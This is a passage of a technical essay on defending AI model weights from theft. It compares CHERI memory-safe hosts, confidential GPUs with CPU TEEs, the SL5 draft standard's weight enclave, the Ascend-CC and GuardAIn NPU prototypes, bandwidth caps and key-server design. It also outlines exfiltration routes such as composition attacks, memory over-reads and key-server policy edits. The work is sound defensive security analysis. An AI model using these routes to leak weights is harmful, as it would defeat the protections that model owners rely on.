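The first candidates for conversion are the network services and the front end, including the encryption library and any image decoders. Strangers can send them data directly, their source code is mostly available, and similar programs have needed few changes. A hybrid kernel is enough to run them.

The loader, or at least the part that handles the decryption key, should be converted next because it is a small program that protects the entire model. It should run in its own process, because a bug in a legacy worker that shared its memory could expose the key regardless of the loader's bounds.

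The kernel core comes third, mainly because remote attackers can reach its network code, as the FreeBSD bug in RPCSEC_GSS showed. Converting it would do much less against local attackers until the operator also converted the open part of the GPU driver, which comes fourth. That is the last step the operator can take without NVIDIA's help.

This order assumes that attackers start outside the host. If customers can run their own programs on it, as on many cloud servers, an attacker can skip the front end and attack the kernel or the GPU driver directly. The operator should then convert those two together, before anything else.

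## Would it be better to keep plaintext weights away from the host?

Even if an operator converted everything it could without NVIDIA's help, the weights would still be unencrypted in the memory of a legacy worker, where the kernel can read them too. The alternative is to assume an attacker already controls the host and give the host only encrypted weights, which the accelerator decrypts in its own memory. A bug in the host's kernel or driver then exposes only ciphertext.

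### The SL5 draft

RAND's report on securing model weights defines five security levels. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what SL5 might require. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029.

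They have in mind an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of publicly known techniques and work for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Such an attacker would probably know of far more than the ten bugs in the earlier calculation.

The draft therefore puts the weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated network in a single building, inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Its main technical requirements for the enclave are:

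- The accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host can reach. The host cannot override this, even with full privileges.
- Data reaches the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator must cut off the host's access before decrypting anything, and must finish encrypting the results before restoring that access.
- Accelerators encrypt everything they send to each other, and keep their keys in a component that the host cannot read.
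- An accelerator runs only signed code, including the small programs, or operators, that carry out each step of a model's arithmetic.
- The enclave's computers run only the software they need, all of it tested and signed, and nobody can write and run code there interactively.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave.

Even if every operator is signed, a compromised host could combine operators to leak the weights. Suppose one signed operator copies an array of numbers and another sends an array out as the model's answer. The host could run the first on the weights and then the second on the copy. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They suggest either having the accelerator's firmware check that operators run in an approved order, or combining operators into larger programs that have been verified not to leak the weights.

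They say that current commercial accelerators still do not meet these requirements. The draft leaves open whether suitable ones will be available in time.

### A limit on outgoing data

Unlike every other defence discussed so far, the bandwidth limit does not depend on how many bugs the attacker has. If an operator wants the theft of an 80 GB model to take at least a year, it can cap outgoing data at about 2.5 KB per second, which is about 630 tokens per second at four bytes of text per token. For a model with a trillion one-byte parameters, the cap could be about 32 KB per second, or 8,000 tokens per second.

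Thiergart and colleagues leave the limits open. They note that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. An operator can save bandwidth by processing results inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

A cap does little to protect secrets such as decryption keys, which are small enough to leak even through a slow side channel. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on running models inside protected hardware, notes that operators may keep encrypted weights in less secure places such as cloud storage. An attacker who had already copied the encrypted file from there would need only the key.

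The SL5 design is also mainly for an AI company that runs its models internally to automate research. The model server in the earlier examples answers strangers over the internet, so it could not join the design's network, which has no outside connections. Its operator could still adopt the accelerator requirements.

### CHERI's absence from the draft

The draft mentions neither CHERI nor memory safety, even in its control specifications or its appendix of open questions. Its nearest controls are to separate the host from the accelerator and to test and sign software. Testing may find memory errors, but a signature shows only that someone approved the program.

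Thiergart and colleagues give no reason for the omission, but it may be that memory safety on the host matters less once the design treats the host as hostile. This is likelier than an omission based on scope alone. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves most other controls to later versions, but a CHERI server processor would also take years to design and buy.

### How a confidential GPU receives the weights

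Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deliver weights to an accelerator that can decrypt them. In one, only the accelerator has the key, and the CPU passes along data it cannot read. In the other, the CPU decrypts the weights inside a TEE, which the host's operating system cannot read, and encrypts them again for the accelerator.

NVIDIA's confidential GPUs use the CPU in this second way. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, explain that these GPUs need a TEE on the host CPU and exchange data with it through an encrypted buffer. Combined with Pattern Labs and Anthropic's procedure for releasing keys, loading a model goes roughly like this:

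1. The operator starts a virtual machine inside the CPU's TEE. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and stops the host's kernel and hypervisor from reading it.
2. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation, a signed statement of what the device is and which firmware it runs. The two then set up an encrypted channel.
3. The virtual machine sends its own attestation to a key server, along with a temporary public key.
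4. The key server checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' decryption key with the temporary public key, and sends it back.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory.
6. It encrypts them again for the GPU and places the ciphertext in a "bounce buffer", from which the GPU can read.
7. The GPU fetches the ciphertext by DMA and decrypts it on the device.

An attacker who controls the host's kernel, or a hijacked network card that reads the bounce buffer, gets only ciphertext. But at step 5 the weights are in plaintext on the CPU, in a virtual machine that normally also contains a guest operating system, the GPU driver, NVIDIA's closed libraries and PyTorch.

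Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation still relies on a CPU TEE for memory isolation and code checks, whereas SL5 requires the accelerator to control both. They add that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

### What confidential mode costs

Chrapek and colleagues rented an H100 GPU with 94 GB of memory from Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model on it. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 4.4% to 7.5%. The loss was smaller with longer inputs and with more requests processed together, because the GPU spent more of its time on arithmetic and less on encrypted transfers and starting programs. Training would probably lose more throughput because it moves much more data between CPU and GPU.

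The 80 GB example model would just fit on such a GPU. Larger models have to be split across GPUs, but the H100 does not encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between them, so the operator has to send that traffic through the host to protect it. Between separate confidential machines, the cited limit is 3 GB/s, compared with 40 GB/s without confidential mode. A model spread over 16 accelerators could become much slower.

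The H100 also leaves its own memory unencrypted. Blackwell GPUs encrypt both their memory and NVLink, but as of September 2025, no cloud provider offered the B100, a Blackwell GPU, in confidential mode.

An operator with a small model can run it without a GPU. On a single Intel processor, the same Llama model lost 5.5–10.7% of its throughput inside a virtual machine protected by TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines. For small batches of short requests, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the protected CPU. A CPU with both a TEE and CHERI could protect such a model from the host's kernel and from memory errors in the inference program, but none of the CHERI hardware described earlier is a server processor of this kind.

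### Ascend-CC and GuardAIn

Researchers at Huawei and ETH Zurich have built prototypes that do not trust the CPU at all. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, changed the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, an accelerator of the type known as a neural processing unit (NPU). Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, in *GUARDAIN*, present a closely related design for the same chip. Both work in the following way:

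1. The model's owner and the user each agree on a key with the NPU. Their messages pass through the host, but the host cannot learn the keys. The NPU also proves which firmware it is running.
2. The host copies the encrypted weights, operators and input into the NPU's memory, and tells the NPU to run the model.
3. The NPU removes the host's access to that memory, using its own counterpart of an IOMMU.
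4. It checks that the queued tasks point to the approved operators in the approved order. The owner and user supply authentication codes for this check, which the host cannot forge.
5. It decrypts the weights and input in place and runs the model.
6. It encrypts the answer with the user's key, and only then lets the host read it.

The host might try to declare that the answer's memory overlaps the weights, so that the NPU would release both. GuardAIn's firmware tracks allocated memory and rejects such requests.

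These steps closely match SL5's requirements for memory isolation and encrypted paths, and Thiergart and colleagues name Ascend-CC as a promising approach. With Ascend-CC, Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters generally took less than 0.1% longer to answer. A model with only 125 million parameters was 16% slower on 50-token inputs, but only 0.9% slower on inputs of about 2,000 tokens. These figures can't be fairly compared with the H100's because the hardware and test conditions were different.

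Decryption makes loading a model slower. The NPU's general-purpose cores decrypt at most 6.1 GB/s, so decrypting a 62.5 GB share of weights would take at least 10 seconds, on top of the 2.5-second transfer in the earlier example. An operator who loads a model once and runs it for days would hardly notice the delay.

### What the prototypes leave open

Each prototype protects a model on one NPU with 32 GB of memory, so the 80 GB example model would need at least three NPUs. Dhar and colleagues say that splitting a model this way would require dedicated encryption hardware. The connection between these NPUs carries 480 Gbit/s, or 60 GB/s, about ten times the prototype's best encryption speed.

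Only one customer can use an NPU at a time. The Ascend-CC paper treats sharing as irrelevant for large language models because they fill the memory anyway, but the GuardAIn paper acknowledges the one-customer limit as a drawback. The host can also see the model's structure, such as the number and order of its layers, though not the weights.

Both papers exclude side channels. The GuardAIn paper also excludes bugs in the operators, even though such a bug could copy part of the weights into a user's answer. Task checks would not prevent this, because the faulty operator is approved.

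Encrypting all data that enters or leaves the NPU protects the weights from someone who taps the connection to the host. The researchers argue that physical access to the machine therefore does not help an attacker, but someone could still open the NPU and probe the memory holding the decrypted weights. The SL5 draft requires tamper protection there too for this reason.

### A memory error inside the TEE

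Suppose the operator moves the example model server into a confidential virtual machine without fixing its Heartbleed-like bug. The TEE stops the host's kernel from reading the server's memory, but the server still copies weights into its reply to the client.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this kind of risk, in which bugs in code that parses data inside the TEE could let an attacker read confidential memory or take over the program. A client could exploit such bugs, and so could someone who controls the host, by posing as a network server and sending malformed replies to the programs inside the TEE that fetch keys, look up addresses or set up encrypted connections. Python, PyTorch and the guest's Linux kernel add more code that might have bugs.

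CHERI could help with these bugs because it works inside a TEE's boundary. Developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel with formally verified isolation, describe a similar gap in a presentation. Their kernel guarantees that programs cannot interfere with each other, but does not make the C code within each program memory-safe, so they propose combining it with CHERI.

### A small component for keys and decryption

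The closed NVIDIA libraries would again be an obstacle to porting everything in the virtual machine. A more realistic plan is to have one small pure-capability program hold the key and do the decryption, while the legacy driver handles only ciphertext. The design below is an inference from the parts already described.

The program would have two compartments. The first talks to the key server and parses its replies. The second holds the 32-byte key and a private buffer of, say, 16 MiB. It decrypts one piece of the weights into that buffer, re-encrypts it with a key it shares with the GPU, writes the result to a buffer that the driver can read, and erases the plaintext. A 62.5 GB share of the weights would take about 3,700 pieces. At any moment, less than 0.03% of that share would be in plaintext on the CPU, compared with 3.2% in the 2 GB transfer buffer described earlier.

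An attacker who took over the first compartment with a malformed reply would hold no capability to the key or the private buffer. The seL4 presentation gives a comparable example from an embedded system, where CHERI confines an attack to the network compartment and keeps it away from the flash storage and the internals of the software updater.

The program would still need a TEE, because without one a compromised kernel could read the key and collect the pieces one by one. CHERI also would not catch mistakes that involve no memory error, such as accepting a forged attestation. A thief with an administrator's account could change the key server's rules and request the key directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example in which a simple policy edit is enough.

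### Would present GPUs accept it?

NVIDIA's current interface probably does not allow this design. Chrapek and colleagues say existing CUDA programs run unchanged in confidential mode. These programs pass plaintext to NVIDIA's libraries when they copy data to the GPU, so NVIDIA's software must do the encryption. Dhar and colleagues also classify the driver in NVIDIA's design as trusted. To keep the driver away from the weights, NVIDIA would have to let another program agree on a key with the GPU and submit data already encrypted with that key.

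The operator could try a partial workaround on an ordinary GPU, without CHERI. The loader would send the encrypted file to the GPU as normal data, and a GPU program would decrypt it there. The host's transfer buffers would then contain only ciphertext, so an over-read of them could not reveal the weights. But the key would still have to pass through NVIDIA's libraries, and an attacker who could run code in the worker could copy the decrypted weights back to the host.

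With Ascend-CC and GuardAIn, the driver needs to handle only ciphertext. The weights are already encrypted with a key that the owner shares with the NPU, so no program on the host has to decrypt them. The small component would then do little more than manage keys, and it could run on a different machine.

The same is true of the key server that NVIDIA-based systems use in steps 3 and 4. It exchanges only short network messages and needs no GPU or closed library. An operator could probably build one today as a pure-capability program on a Morello board. This would be a good use of CHERI, because the server must parse attestations from machines that may be hostile, and one leaked key can expose the whole model.

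A separate key server on a development board would not meet RAND's recommendations for its top two security levels. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, those recommendations require the key to stay inside a TEE.

### Capabilities in the accelerator's own software

The accelerator's firmware has to process the host's commands even if the host is hostile. On the Ascend 910A, that firmware includes a small Linux kernel. A memory error in the firmware could give the host access to the decrypted weights, so the firmware would be a strong candidate for pure-capability code. Capabilities inside the accelerator could also stop some operator bugs that GuardAIn excludes, if the faulty operator reads outside its own data.

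Only the manufacturer can make these changes. In a presentation, Moore (2024) listed a CHERI-enabled machine learning accelerator that Google Research was releasing as open source, so at least one large company has worked on the idea.

For an operator with NVIDIA GPUs, confidential mode is the better first step. It blocks an attacker who controls the host's kernel, and it reduced throughput by less than 8% in the H100 test. It is also on the market, whereas nobody sells a CHERI server processor. CHERI would be most useful afterwards, for the code that the TEE's security depends on.

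| Approach | What the operator must trust | Main attacks that remain | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly converted CHERI host | The kernel, GPU driver, closed libraries, devices and administrators | Driver exploits, malicious devices, poisoned libraries, stolen credentials | Mixed deployments on Morello, without a GPU server |
| Confidential GPU with a CPU TEE | The CPU's TEE, all software in the virtual machine, the GPU and its firmware | Memory errors and poisoned libraries in the virtual machine, misuse of the key server, side channels, physical attacks | H100 machines for rent |
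| Confidential GPU plus a pure-capability key component | The same, but with less code near the key | The same, except for most memory errors in the component | Parts only; no CPU combines the necessary TEE with CHERI |
| Ascend-CC or GuardAIn | The NPU, its firmware and the operators | Firmware and operator bugs, side channels, tampering with the NPU | Prototypes on a single NPU |
| SL5 weight enclave | The accelerator, the bandwidth limiter and the staff with access | Insiders, supply chain attacks, stolen keys if the attacker has the encrypted file | A draft standard; current accelerators fall short |
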